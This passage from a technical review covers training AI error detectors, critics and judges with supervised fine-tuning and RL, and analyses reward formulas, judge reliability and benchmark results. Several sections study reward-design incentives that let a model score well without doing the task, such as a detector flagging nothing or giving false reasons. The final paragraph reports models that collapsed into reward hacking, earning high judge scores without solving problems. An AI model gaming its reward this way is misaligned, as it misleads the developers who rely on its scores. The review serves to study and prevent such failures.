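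Critic-4B's F1 rose by almost 9 points, but Yang and colleagues report no score after SFT alone, so RL's share of the gain is unknown. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, supplied both the training and test labels, so the higher F1 may partly reflect closer agreement with Sonnet's labeling patterns. Another experiment provides some independent evidence that the detector finds real errors. Other models rewrote each part of an answer until Critic-4B accepted it or they reached a limit of eight attempts. With this help, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a table test rose from 49.5% to 54.0%, measured against gold answers rather than Sonnet's judgments.

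### RL or more data?

Few of these studies separate the effect of RL from that of more labelled data. The idea critics were trained on more new examples in GRPO than in SFT, and SWE-Critix on about ten times as many. Neither study trained a comparison model on the extra labels with SFT. The extra examples had no written critiques, but a developer could still have used them to train the verdict alone. Hu and Chong also did not test whether RL alone would be enough, but they plan to try a version without SFT. The question matters in practice because their RL stage took about 533 hours on 128 processors, while SFT took 15 hours on the same number.

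*Critique to Verify* comes closer to a fair comparison, because its RL stage used a balanced selection from the data already collected for SFT. The verifiers helped choose among 16 attempted solutions to each problem. With the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the chosen answers were correct 55.5% of the time after SFT and 58.2% after RL. Simply taking the most common answer gave 55.7%, so the verifier improved on that method only after RL. RL improved the 7-billion-parameter version's result by only 0.8 points.

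The mock-politeness study has the best controls. GRPO used the same annotations as SFT and raised accuracy from 62.0% to 66.7%. Two more passes of SFT over the same examples gave 61.6%, so extra training time does not explain the gain. Kang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on its own correct outputs, which added 1 point. GRPO may have done better because it directly penalises wrong outputs, which that method does not. The test has only 216 questions, so the gain over SFT is about ten questions. The gain is probably real, though, because repeated evaluations ranged from 58.8% to 62.0% for the SFT model and from 66.2% to 66.7% for a GRPO model.

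### More reliable or more skilled

GRPO raised the mock-politeness model's greedy accuracy (its accuracy when it always writes the most likely next token) by 4 to 5 points. Kang and colleagues also measured pass@8, the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in eight tries. Pass@8 was 93.1% before GRPO and 93.5% after.

They take this as support for Yang Yue and colleagues' 2025 argument that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do. Suppose a detector finds the goose deadlock in three reports out of ten. GRPO can reinforce those three until the detector finds it nearly every time. If the detector never finds the deadlock, every group on that input has equal rewards, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The detector might still learn to find the deadlock from practice on other bugs, so the argument does not rule out new skills.

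The flat pass@8 is weak evidence for this view, however. Most of the questions have four options, so random guessing would get at least one of eight tries right 90% of the time, which left pass@8 little room to rise. Kang and colleagues corrected for similar luck. With 16 tries, the model scored 31.4 points above its greedy accuracy, but after they allowed for lucky guesses, only 4.2 points of that gap reflected skill that RL could make reliable. The problem is worse for a detector that answers only yes or no, since random guessing would get at least one of eight verdicts right more than 99% of the time. To see whether RL has taught such a detector anything new, a developer would have to test the error locations or explanations it gives.

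The plateau in the same study is more convincing. Further rounds of GRPO left accuracy at around 70%, but when Kang and colleagues added more SFT on the expert's reasoning between rounds, it reached 71.8% in one run and 74.5% in another. The model could still learn things from the expert's annotations that it had not learned through GRPO alone.

Results from the idea critics weakly suggest that GRPO taught them new skills. When Bai and colleagues collected critiques for SFT, they recorded how much help the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, needed to reach the right label. The table shows how much GRPO changed accuracy on each group of test items.

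| Help the teacher needed | 9B critic | 35B critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 points | −1.0 points |
| A hint | +4.2 points | +5.4 points |
| The answer | +7.4 points | +3.8 points |

GRPO helped most where the teacher was weak, so the critics probably learned something from the outcomes that they could not have copied from the teacher. This may not have been a new skill, because the critics might already have got these items right on some tries after SFT. Bai and colleagues did not measure that.

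### When the SFT reasoning is wrong

The examples that a detector imitates during supervised fine-tuning often contain bad reasoning even when their verdicts are right. For *Critique to Verify*, a small model wrote critiques after being shown the correct solution, and the pipeline kept only those with the right verdict. People then checked two samples of 30 critiques each and found 24 accurate in one and 23 in the other. If RL corrects the bad reasoning a detector picks up from such examples, developers can worry less about flaws in the examples.

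In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this on school arithmetic problems with a 1-billion-parameter model. They took correct worked solutions and inserted errors such as a swapped operator or an invented number. A third of the corrupted versions had errors in both the steps and the final answer, a third only in the steps, and a third only in the answer. They varied the type and position of the error and the share of corrupted solutions, which gave 361 versions of the SFT data, including a clean one. After SFT, they ran GRPO on the original problems, with correct final answers as the gold standard.

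With two tries per problem, the model scored 43.6% after clean SFT and an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. GRPO brought the average to about 60% at every level of corruption. The lowest-scoring version solved almost no problems after SFT alone, but the lowest-scoring version after GRPO, which may have been a different one, was only 1.8 points below the clean one. Misra and colleagues report that accuracy after SFT had no correlation with accuracy after GRPO, but this adds little because the scores after GRPO hardly varied.

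After SFT on eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the model scored 69.3% after GRPO. It scored 60.7% with clean SFT on thousands of full solutions, and 35.0% with no SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of an answer from SFT and the reasoning from RL, and suggest that too much SFT can limit what it tries during RL. But eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%. Wrong sums are unlikely to be better teaching material than correct ones, so the results of single runs may vary a lot. The advantage of small format-only sets over full solutions is better supported, because nearly all of these small sets, which had from 8 to 256 examples, beat every set of full solutions.

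On mock politeness, by contrast, the model that had learned the expert's reasoning as well as the format did better after GRPO. It reached 66.7% in both runs, while the model that had learned only the format reached 60.2% and 58.8%. Misra and colleagues trained for much longer, which may explain part of the difference. Their model had also probably learned the necessary arithmetic before SFT, since with GRPO alone it solved 80.1% of the problems when given 32 tries at each. Recognizing hidden hostility in court dialogue may depend more on the expert's examples.

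An error detector can completely misunderstand a piece of code and still have an even chance of giving the right verdict. A reward for the verdict alone would then reinforce the misunderstanding about half the time, and RL would be much slower to correct it. In an arithmetic problem, a reward for the answer discourages wrong steps more reliably, because a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer.

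## Rewards computed from labelled errors: a 4-billion-parameter detector in full

Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter detector called Scout. It reads an agent's run, writes an analysis of every step and labels each step correct or incorrect. People had already labelled the steps of the training runs, so a short program can compute the reward and RL needs no judge model. The reward still needs careful design, because several obvious formulas reward the detector for finding no errors.

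### How people marked the mistakes

The runs come from three benchmarks: SWE-bench, where agents resolve real software issues; Terminal-Bench, where they carry out tasks in a command-line terminal; and BixBench, where they analyse biological data. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout on software and terminal runs and kept the biology runs for testing.

A step counts as an error if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision that changes something, so reading a file does not count. The decision must be wrong given what the agent knew at the time. It must also lead away from any path that could still solve the task. A run can contain an error and still succeed if the agent later makes up for it.

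When the two annotators of a run disagreed about its first mistake, a third decided. The two annotators' agreement was fairly good, but for the biology runs the annotation screen also showed suggestions from a language model. Although the instructions told annotators to check every step themselves, seeing the same suggestions may have made them agree more often.

For the software and terminal runs, Rahman and colleagues took step labels from two earlier datasets, then checked and standardised them. One dataset is from *CodeTracer* (2026), whose researchers labelled the runs themselves with the reference solution at hand. They worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had caused the problem. This is a sensible way to find a cause, but it fits poorly with the rule that a step counts as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time.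 An agent can make a reasonable guess that turns out badly, and an annotator who knows the answer may mark it as an error. Rahman and colleagues' check may have removed such labels, but if some remain, Scout has to flag steps that looked fine when the agent took them.

### Explanations written from the answers

The labels show which steps are wrong but not why, and SFT requires complete analyses for the detector to imitate. Rahman and colleagues gave each run and its gold labels to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote a step-by-step analysis. A program extracted the verdicts from the analysis and made Gemini try again until every verdict matched the labels. This produced analyses for all 2,416 software and terminal runs, and 1,904 of them were used for training.

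Without the labels, Gemini 3 Flash located the first mistake in only 12% of the faulty software runs and 32% of the faulty terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues argue that showing it the labels keeps its reasoning accurate, but the labels guarantee only correct verdicts, as they did for the teacher that Zhang and colleagues used. In most faulty runs, the model is probably explaining an answer it would not have reached without the labels.

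SFT updated all the parameters of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. It made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, with the loss computed only on the analysis. The context window was 128,000 tokens, enough for long runs.

In the RL stage, Scout trained on the same runs for eight passes, or about 480 updates. At each update it wrote four analyses of each of 32 runs, 128 in all, and GRPO compared the four rewards for each run. The learning rate was 0.000001, and beta, the weight of the KL penalty, was 0.001. Since RL used no new labels, comparing Scout before and after RL would be fairer than the comparison Hu and Chong made for SWE-Critix.

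An analysis could be up to about 8,000 tokens long. That allows about 260 tokens per step for a run of average length but only 40 per step for the longest runs, which have 200 steps. An analysis without a readable verdict received no reward.

### Deriving the reward

Of the 74,739 steps in the training data, 6,994 (about 9%) are wrong. A detector that calls every step correct would therefore be right 91% of the time but useless, because it would flag no errors. This strategy is under-flagging, though Rahman and colleagues describe it as over-flagging.

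Developers often deal with rare errors by balancing the data. Hu and Chong, for example, chose their RL runs so that half had failed and half had succeeded. Steps can't be balanced this way because each run has its own mix of correct and wrong ones, so the reward has to correct for the imbalance.

Suppose a faulty run has 20 steps, 2 of them wrong, and Scout catches one of the wrong steps but also flags two correct steps. Its recall on correct steps, R_c, is 16/18, or 0.89, and its recall on incorrect steps, R_i, is 1/2. The table shows the score that each of five possible rewards would give this analysis and four others.

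| Reward | Calls every step correct | Calls every step wrong | One false alarm, nothing caught | One caught, two false alarms | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are right | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 if every label is right, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (R_c + R_i) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 1 |
| R_c × R_i | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Scout's full reward | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1 |

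If the reward is the share of right labels, calling every step correct pays better than catching one of the two mistakes.

Rewarding an analysis only when every label is right gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a detector correctly labels 95% of correct steps and half of wrong steps, and its errors are independent. On a run of 30 steps with 6 wrong ones, it would get every label right less than once in 200 attempts. In nearly every group of four analyses, all four rewards would then be 0, and equal rewards give GRPO no training signal.

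Averaging the two recalls gives a reward of 0.5 for calling every step correct. Rahman and colleagues write that this strategy is hard to beat because most steps are correct. The way GRPO scales rewards explains why, since under the formula alone, flagging steps at random would also average 0.5, however rare the wrong steps are. Suppose that three of the four analyses of the 20-step run call every step correct, while the fourth flags one step at random. Nine times in ten the flagged step is correct, and the reward falls slightly, to 0.47. One time in ten it is wrong, and the reward rises to 0.75. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the small loss and the large gain become advantages of the same size, −1.5 and +1.5. Training therefore discourages flagging nine times as often as it encourages it, and the policy drifts towards flagging nothing.

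The product of the recalls removes this problem. Calling every step correct makes R_i zero and calling every step wrong makes R_c zero, so both strategies earn 0. A random flag that misses now does no worse than flagging nothing, and one that hits does much better. However, if none of the four analyses catches a real mistake, all four earn 0 and the group is wasted. Rahman and colleagues therefore add a term for the overall verdict on whether the run contains a mistake:

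reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

On a faulty run the step score is R_c × R_i, so the example earns 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3, or 0.61. An analysis whose only flag is a false alarm still earns 0.3, because the run does contain a mistake. So Scout can learn to recognise that a run has gone wrong before it can find the faulty step.

A clean run has no incorrect steps, so R_i is undefined. The step score is then 1 if Scout marks every step as correct and 0 if it flags any. A single false alarm also makes the overall verdict wrong, so the reward for a clean run is either 1 or 0. Full reward therefore requires every label to be right, but this is much easier on a clean run because Scout only has to avoid flagging any step.

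The rule for clean runs partly restores the incentive for the lazy strategy of calling every step correct. About 55% of the training runs have no labelled mistake, so a detector that used this strategy would earn 0.55 on average. Flagging every step would earn about 0.14. The product stops Scout from earning reward by flagging nothing in a faulty run, but the average reward for flagging nothing is also limited because faulty and clean runs are almost equally common. If only one training run in ten contained a mistake, flagging nothing would earn 0.9.

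The reward also doesn't directly measure the skill Rahman and colleagues care about most, which is finding the first mistake. Wrong steps tend to cluster. On terminal tasks, 58% of the steps that follow a wrong step are also wrong, compared with 5% of those that follow a correct one. In a run of 30 steps with six wrong ones in a row, an analysis that misses the first wrong step and catches the other five gets a reward of 0.88. An analysis that catches all six but also raises a false alarm at the start of the run gets 0.97, although anyone who uses its first flag to find where the run went wrong will look in the wrong place. RL could therefore raise the reward without making Scout better at finding first mistakes, even though the labels are exact and no judge model is involved.

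### Six large judges on the same task

Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 runs as a benchmark, TRAVERSE, to measure how hard the task is. It has 600 software runs, 721 terminal runs and 102 biology runs. (They report only 565 software runs in the corpus they selected from, so the counts are inconsistent.) Six large models read each run in a single prompt and returned the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if they found none.

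| Judge | Exact step, software | Exact step, terminal | Precision / recall, software | Precision / recall, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 60% / 71% | 81% / 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 65% / 62% | 83% / 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 66% / 32% | 84% / 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 61% / 82% | 79% / 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 64% / 66% | 79% / 92% |
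| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 58% / 74% | 80% / 84% |
| Flag every run | – | – | 51% / 100% | 75% / 100% |

The columns for the exact step cover only the faulty runs. Every judge found the first mistake in fewer than a third of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower than the others on software, mostly because it flagged so few runs. When it flagged a faulty software run, it picked the exact step about 23% of the time, not much less than GPT-5.5's 27%.

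The best F1 is 88% on terminal runs and 70% on software runs. Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures are much easier to detect in terminal runs, but most of the difference comes from the share of runs that contain a mistake. Three quarters of the terminal runs do, so a detector that flagged every run would have an F1 of 86%. GPT-5.5 came close to doing that, flagging about 80% of the correct terminal runs.

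On the biology tasks, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63% of the faulty runs. The biology runs are much shorter, averaging around 10 steps, and only 38 of them are faulty.

Results on another benchmark, Who&When, are similar. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

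The models may struggle partly because of how the run is presented to them. *CodeTracer* first sorts a run into a tree that separates steps that only inspect the environment from steps that change it. The model then searches the tree for evidence. With the full system, GPT-5's F1 at finding the steps that contributed to a failure rose from 19% to 48%. Finding these steps is a different task from naming the first mistake, but the result suggests that large models would do better on TRAVERSE with similar help.

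### How well Scout works

Rahman and colleagues kept 258 software and terminal runs out of training, 133 with a mistake and 125 without. They planned to compare the large models with Scout after SFT alone and after both stages. They state that the finished Scout locates first mistakes better than the large models, flags neither too much nor too little, and can also locate mistakes in the biology runs. However, their tables give no scores for Scout on any of these tests, so we can't tell how large its lead is or how much of it came from RL.

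The paper does give numbers for a more practical test, in which Scout chooses among several attempts at the same task. Scout estimates the probability that each attempt is correct and selects the attempt with the highest probability.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had collected most of these attempts to test a selection method that requires no training. The method uses a large model to score each attempt. It takes the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of the single score the model would write. If the model gives 18 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%, the result is 16.8. Ordinary whole-number scores had tied in 27% of comparisons.

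| How the answer was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash selects | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro selects | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Averaged scores, no training | 86.4% | – |
| Scout selects | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The Terminal-Bench result is impressive. All five attempts at each task came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the gain over a single attempt must come from the selection. The gain may also be close to the most that selection can achieve. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a later paper, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report that perfect selection among five attempts by GPT-5.5 would have solved 92.1% of the tasks. Scout's lead over the other selectors is less certain, because out of only 89 tasks it solved about three more than the method without training and about five more than Gemini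 3.1 Pro.

The SWE-bench gain is smaller than it looks because one of the three models that produced the attempts, Claude Opus 4.5, scores 76.8% on its own, according to Kwok and colleagues. Scout's selection beat that by 1.2 points, or six issues.

Scout's training runs also came from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, so it may have learned from other agents' labelled runs on some of the same tasks. The biology tasks avoid this problem. On those tasks, Scout chose among 16 attempts per task, and the success rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. This is some evidence that Scout's ability to rank whole runs transfers, but ranking them doesn't require finding the first mistake.

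### Limits of the labels

Labels for individual steps are expensive because at least two people have to search each run. Hu and Chong used unit tests to label about 119,000 runs. Those labels cost far less per run but only show whether the agent succeeded. Scout's training data has only 1,904 runs, but each has about 31 labels instead of one.

The labels also don't match what many users would mean by a failed run. In 588 of the 2,518 runs in the corpus, the agent failed but annotators found no single decisive mistake. Every step in these runs is labelled "correct", so during training Scout earns the full reward for passing such a run and nothing for flagging it. Judging from the reported counts, these runs make up 42% of all the runs without a marked mistake. In another 343 runs, the agent made a marked mistake but still solved the task, and Scout has to flag those.

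Altogether, the label differs from the outcome of the task in 37% of runs. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find identifiable mistakes, but a user who wants to catch failed runs would need a different reward, perhaps one with a separate term for the outcome. The mismatch may also make the judges' false-alarm rates look worse than they are, if some of the "correct" runs in TRAVERSE had failed.

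Finally, the reward doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true. Scout has to label dozens of steps, so it is less likely to succeed by luck than a detector that gives one yes-or-no verdict. But if an agent edits the wrong file and Scout flags that step for a syntax error that isn't there, the analysis gets the same reward as one that gives the true reason. Rewarding true explanations usually requires a person or another model to read them.

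## Rewards given by a larger model acting as judge

A program that graded Scout's explanations would have to recognise the same error in many wordings. "The loop keeps the extensions lock while it waits" and "this hangs whenever an extension needs the list" describe the same bug in goose but share almost no words. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, reports that a standard measure of word overlap gives low and uninformative scores when it compares models' code reviews with human ones. It has GPT-4o grade the reviews from 1 to 5 instead. Developers who train detectors on free-text reports similarly have a larger model grade each report, and use the grade as the reward.

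### How a report becomes a number

For each rollout, the training program gives the judge a prompt containing the work under review, the detector's report and a question, such as whether the report is correct. The prompt may also contain an answer key, such as a description of the known bug. With a key, the judge only has to compare two descriptions of an error instead of finding the error itself.

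Judging is much easier with the correct answer in the prompt. In an experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for false answers in 500 pairs from a question-answering test. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers, where 50% is chance) was 92% with the correct answer in the prompt, 85% with background knowledge instead, and 65% with neither. Part of the advantage comes from simple matching, since a right answer in this test repeats the correct answer in the prompt. A correct bug report rarely repeats the wording of the reference answer, so the advantage is probably smaller for error detectors.

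A small judge can be nearly useless without an answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested models on grading answers to numerical questions about a type of solar cell. Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-14B accepted 46%, and neither agreed with the true grades much more often than chance. Claude Opus did far better but rejected 31% of the correct answers. This is an unusually hard case because the questions concerned statistics that the judges could not look up.

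Reference answers can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judging against them wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. The same problem arises when a bug detector reports a real bug that nobody has fixed yet.

The simplest reply to ask for is "True" or "False". *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives the usual formula for a judge that checks one criterion at a time:

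reward = w if the judge writes "True", otherwise 0

where w is the weight of the criterion. *Sphinx* (2026) derives a checklist of such criteria from the code change itself and rewards reviews that cover the items. It also penalises reviews that are long compared with a reference review, because a longer review is likelier to satisfy more items.

A written verdict leaves out the probability the judge gave it. Suppose that a judge gives "True" a probability of 0.6 for each of eight equally good reports. If the program samples one verdict per report, there is a 98% chance that the group will contain both verdicts, and GRPO will then reinforce some reports and discourage others even though they are equally good. If the program always takes the more likely verdict, all eight reports get full reward, but so would a report with a probability of 0.95. Using the probability itself solves both problems.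 *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes it much as Xie and colleagues compute a detector's confidence, but adds up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "YES". A commercial service may provide probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

A judge can also give a rating instead of a true-or-false verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer tied rewards than verdicts in all eight training settings, which gives GRPO more to learn from. The models trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the less capable judge. A finer scale seems to help only when the judge is good enough to use it.

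The compute needed to run a judge depends mostly on how much text it generates. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to score a right and a wrong solution to each of 200 school arithmetic problems. The second column of the table below shows how often the right solution got the higher score.

| Method | Right solution scored higher | Time |
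|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes", one token | 88.0% | 49 s |
| Rating with a general rubric | 74.5% | 152 s |
| Rating with a reference solution | 86.5% | 360 s |

The cheapest method was also the most accurate here, and it needs no reference solution. It may not be the most accurate when the judge has to trace a bug through several files. Cost matters because RL needs a score for every rollout. Scout's RL stage produced about 61,000 analyses, each of which would have required at least one judge call.

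### SWE-check: a judge with an answer key

SWE-check trained on public code in a replica of Windsurf, Cognition's code editor, with the same tools that it would have in use. Feng and colleagues score each list of reported bugs in three steps:

1. A judge model checks the scope of each item. If any item combines two separate issues, the whole list scores 0.
2. The grader checks whether each item matches one of the known bugs.
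3. A program computes the list's precision P and recall R.

Without the scope check, an item that mentioned a deadlock, a memory leak and a wrong index could match a known bug just by naming so many possibilities. Feng and colleagues mention a language model only for this check, but matching free-text descriptions almost certainly requires one too.

If a change has no known bugs, P and R are both set to 1 when the detector reports nothing and to 0 when it reports anything. Both are also set to 0 if the detector reports nothing on a change with a known bug.

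To measure the detector as a whole, Feng and colleagues average P and R over all the changes, so that a change with ten known bugs counts no more than a change with one. They then combine the two averages:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

This β sets the balance between precision and recall, and is unrelated to the beta that weights the KL penalty. Setting β = 1 gives F1. Early versions of SWE-check used β = 1 and flagged many harmless changes when staff tried them, so the team switched to β = 0.5, which favours precision. For example, a detector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.53, the same as one with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8, but the first has an F0.5 of 0.67 and the second 0.44.

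### Turning F0.5 into a reward

RL needs a reward for each list, but the detector's F0.5 is computed from its average P and R. Each list's own F0.5 would not work as the reward, because the average of those scores differs from the detector's F0.5. For example, if one list has P = 1 and R = 0.2 and another has P = 0.2 and R = 1, their F0.5 scores are 0.56 and 0.24, which average 0.40. But P and R both average 0.6, which gives an F0.5 of 0.6.

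Feng and colleagues get round this with what they call reward linearization. Near the detector's starting point, they replace the curved formula with a flat approximation, a weighted sum of P and R. Such a sum can be averaged without distortion. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) writes the weights only as x and y, but they follow from the slopes of F_β at the starting values of P and R:

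x = (1 + β²)R² / (β²P + R)²

y = (1 + β²)β²P² / (β²P + R)²

Only their ratio matters for deciding which lists are better, and most of the terms cancel:

x / y = R² / (β²P²)

The reward that Feng and colleagues settled on is

reward = ½P + R

so x / y is ½. With β = 0.5, this gives R² / P² = 1/8, and R is about 35% of P. If the starting precision was 0.6, for example, the starting recall was about 0.21. This is an inference, since neither company has published the starting values, and the team may have rounded or adjusted the weights. It would explain why a team that wanted fewer false alarms gave recall twice the weight of precision. A detector that misses most bugs can raise its F0.5 faster by finding more of them, even though F0.5 favours precision.

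The approximation gets worse as the detector moves away from its starting point. Once recall equals precision, the correct ratio is 4 instead of ½, so the fixed reward gives precision an eighth of the relative weight it should have. Feng and colleagues report that the slopes did not change drastically during their runs, and suggest recalculating the slopes if they do.

The table shows the reward for five possible lists on a change with two known bugs.

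| Reported | P | R | ½P + R | F0.5 of this list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One false alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One known bug | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Both known bugs, two false alarms | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Both known bugs | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 |

The reward is higher for the fourth list than for the third, while F0.5 for a single list would rank the third higher. On a change with a known bug, a wild guess scores no lower than reporting nothing.

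Clean changes discourage guessing. Suppose the detector has one suspicion about a change with at most one known bug. Reporting it earns 1.5 if it matches a known bug and 0 otherwise. Reporting nothing earns 1.5 if the change is clean. Reporting therefore has the higher expected reward only if the suspicion is more likely to match a known bug than the change is to be clean. The value of β makes no difference in this case, but the share of clean changes in the training data does. A team that wanted fewer false alarms could add clean changes as well as lower β.

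### False alarms and speed

Before training, the detector's F1 was 0.09 below Claude Opus 4.6's on held-out bugs from the data pipeline and 0.49 below it on Cognition's own code. Training closed the first gap and narrowed the second to 0.29. The improvement on Cognition's code was about twice as large in absolute terms, which suggests that the detector learned more than the peculiarities of the pipeline. Some of the gain may have come from learning to use the editor's tools, which would help on any code.

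Some false alarms occurred because the detector lacked an efficient tool for looking up definitions, not because of the reward. Staff complained that one version kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by checking how a variable was defined. The team added a lookup tool to both the product and the training environment, then retrained the model.

The team trained for speed in a second, much shorter phase. They estimated how long each rollout would take from its number of tokens and tool calls, and subtracted a penalty that rises with the share of users who would have left within that time. Applied Compute published the data behind the penalty, which come from staff using an early version. In 60% of 538 recorded uses, the person had moved on to something else within 10 seconds, and in 81% within 30 seconds.

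At first, the detector got faster with little loss of accuracy by writing less and calling several tools at once. Its accuracy then began to fall more noticeably, and the team chose a point in training where the balance of speed and accuracy suited the product. When they instead included the penalty from the beginning, the model tended to learn a quick, shallow analysis that missed real bugs. The final detector runs about ten times faster than the large models.

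### Judging a critique without an answer key

Essays and research reports often have no list of known errors. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for such writing. Another model, the actor, writes a draft, the critic writes four critiques of it, and the actor makes a revision from each. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, gives the four scores that GRPO compares.

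Kim and colleagues compared three rewards. The last column shows how much the average score on a writing test rose after revision with the trained critic's help. The first drafts averaged 72.33.

| Reward | What the judge reads | What it scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique alone | Task, draft, critique | Six qualities of the critique, such as specificity and accuracy, from 1 to 10 | +1.90 |
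| Revision alone | Task, draft, revision | 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if equal, 0 if worse | +2.11 |
| Both together | All four texts | Whether the critique names a real weakness, the actor follows it and that aspect improves, as one score from 1 to 10 | +2.78 |

The actor also gained 0.97 points when it revised without a critique, so the critiques added roughly 0.9, 1.1 and 1.8 points. Untrained gpt-oss-120B added only about 0.5 as the critic. The content of the critiques mattered, because the gain fell to 0.55 when each draft got a critique of a different draft.

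A judge that sees only the critique can prefer one that looks impressive but is of little use. Two untrained critics commented on the same martial-arts story. The smaller one suggested a few specific additions, including a rival for the hero, and the actor made most of them. The larger one proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, characters, climax and ending, and the actor carried out only parts of it. The judge gave the larger model's critique 9.00 for quality and the smaller one's 8.33. For how well the revision followed the critique, it gave the larger model's 3.50 and the smaller one's 8.75.

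Scoring the revision alone has the opposite weakness. The actor may improve the draft for reasons unrelated to the critique, and the critique is still rewarded. This reward also has only three possible values, so it probably produces more ties than a score from 1 to 10. Some of the joint reward's advantage may come from its finer scale.

Kim and colleagues checked whether the joint reward depends on the choice of judge by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 rollouts. The two judges shared a top choice for 89.5% of the drafts, although ties make such agreement more likely. When both preferred one of two critiques, they agreed 77.9% of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but more than a fifth of the clear preferences would reverse with another judge. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake.

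Kim and colleagues also trained the actor on pairs of drafts and better revisions, so that it would write better first drafts. Three students compared the results on 50 writing tasks. They preferred the actor trained with the joint-reward critic to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques by 35 to 7, with 7 ties. Alternating between training the critic and training the actor improved the actor further, and the students preferred the result by 36 to 5. The students didn't compare the three rewards with one another, so the ranking of the rewards depends entirely on automatic graders.

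The joint reward measures how useful a critique is to one particular actor. Critics trained for smaller actors helped the 8-billion-parameter actor less. After its own training, that actor gained 2.29 points with a critic made for a 3-billion-parameter actor and 3.63 with the matching one. The joint reward is sensible if the goal is better drafts, but it could mislead an error detector, because reporting a real flaw gets little reward if the actor cannot fix it, even though a human reader would want to know about it.

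### Training on a judge's scores alone

If a judge's scores are good enough, a developer can train on work that nobody has labelled. Shen and colleagues tried this on models that solve mathematical problems rather than check solutions. Their reward is the one-token method from the timing comparison:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), where u = (log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ

If s falls below a threshold, the reward is 0. With τ = 1, s is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A smaller τ pushes s towards 0 or 1.

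A model with 125 million parameters learned to solve school arithmetic problems by writing short Python programs. Qwen3-8B judged the programs without running them.

| Source of the reward | Training questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answers | 7,356 | 30.5% |
| Judge | the same 7,356 | 29.2% |
| Judge | about 385,000 | 33.1% |
| Answers by Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | about 384,000 | 28.9% |
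| Answers by GPT-4, with reasoning | about 385,000 | 36.0% |
| Gold answers and judge | both sets | 35.1% |

On the same questions, training with the judge's rewards worked almost as well as training with the gold answers. It worked better only with about fifty times as many questions, which is still useful because unlabelled questions are easy to get. Qwen3-8B was also more useful as a judge than as a source of quick answers, only about half of which matched those in the dataset. Shen and colleagues write that labels from GPT-4 work less well than their rewards, but those labels worked better than the judge's rewards alone. The result reached 40.7% only when the judge was combined with a second scorer already trained on this set of problems.

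On competition problems, a 600-million-parameter model improved from 9.2% to 12.0% when trained with the judge's scores, and to 10.7% with gold answers to the same problems. Adding more unlabelled problems raised the result to 15.5%, and combining both rewards raised it to 16.7%. Mixing in gold answers also made training more stable. Some models trained only on the judge's scores collapsed because they learned to earn high scores without solving the problems, a form of reward hacking described in the next section.

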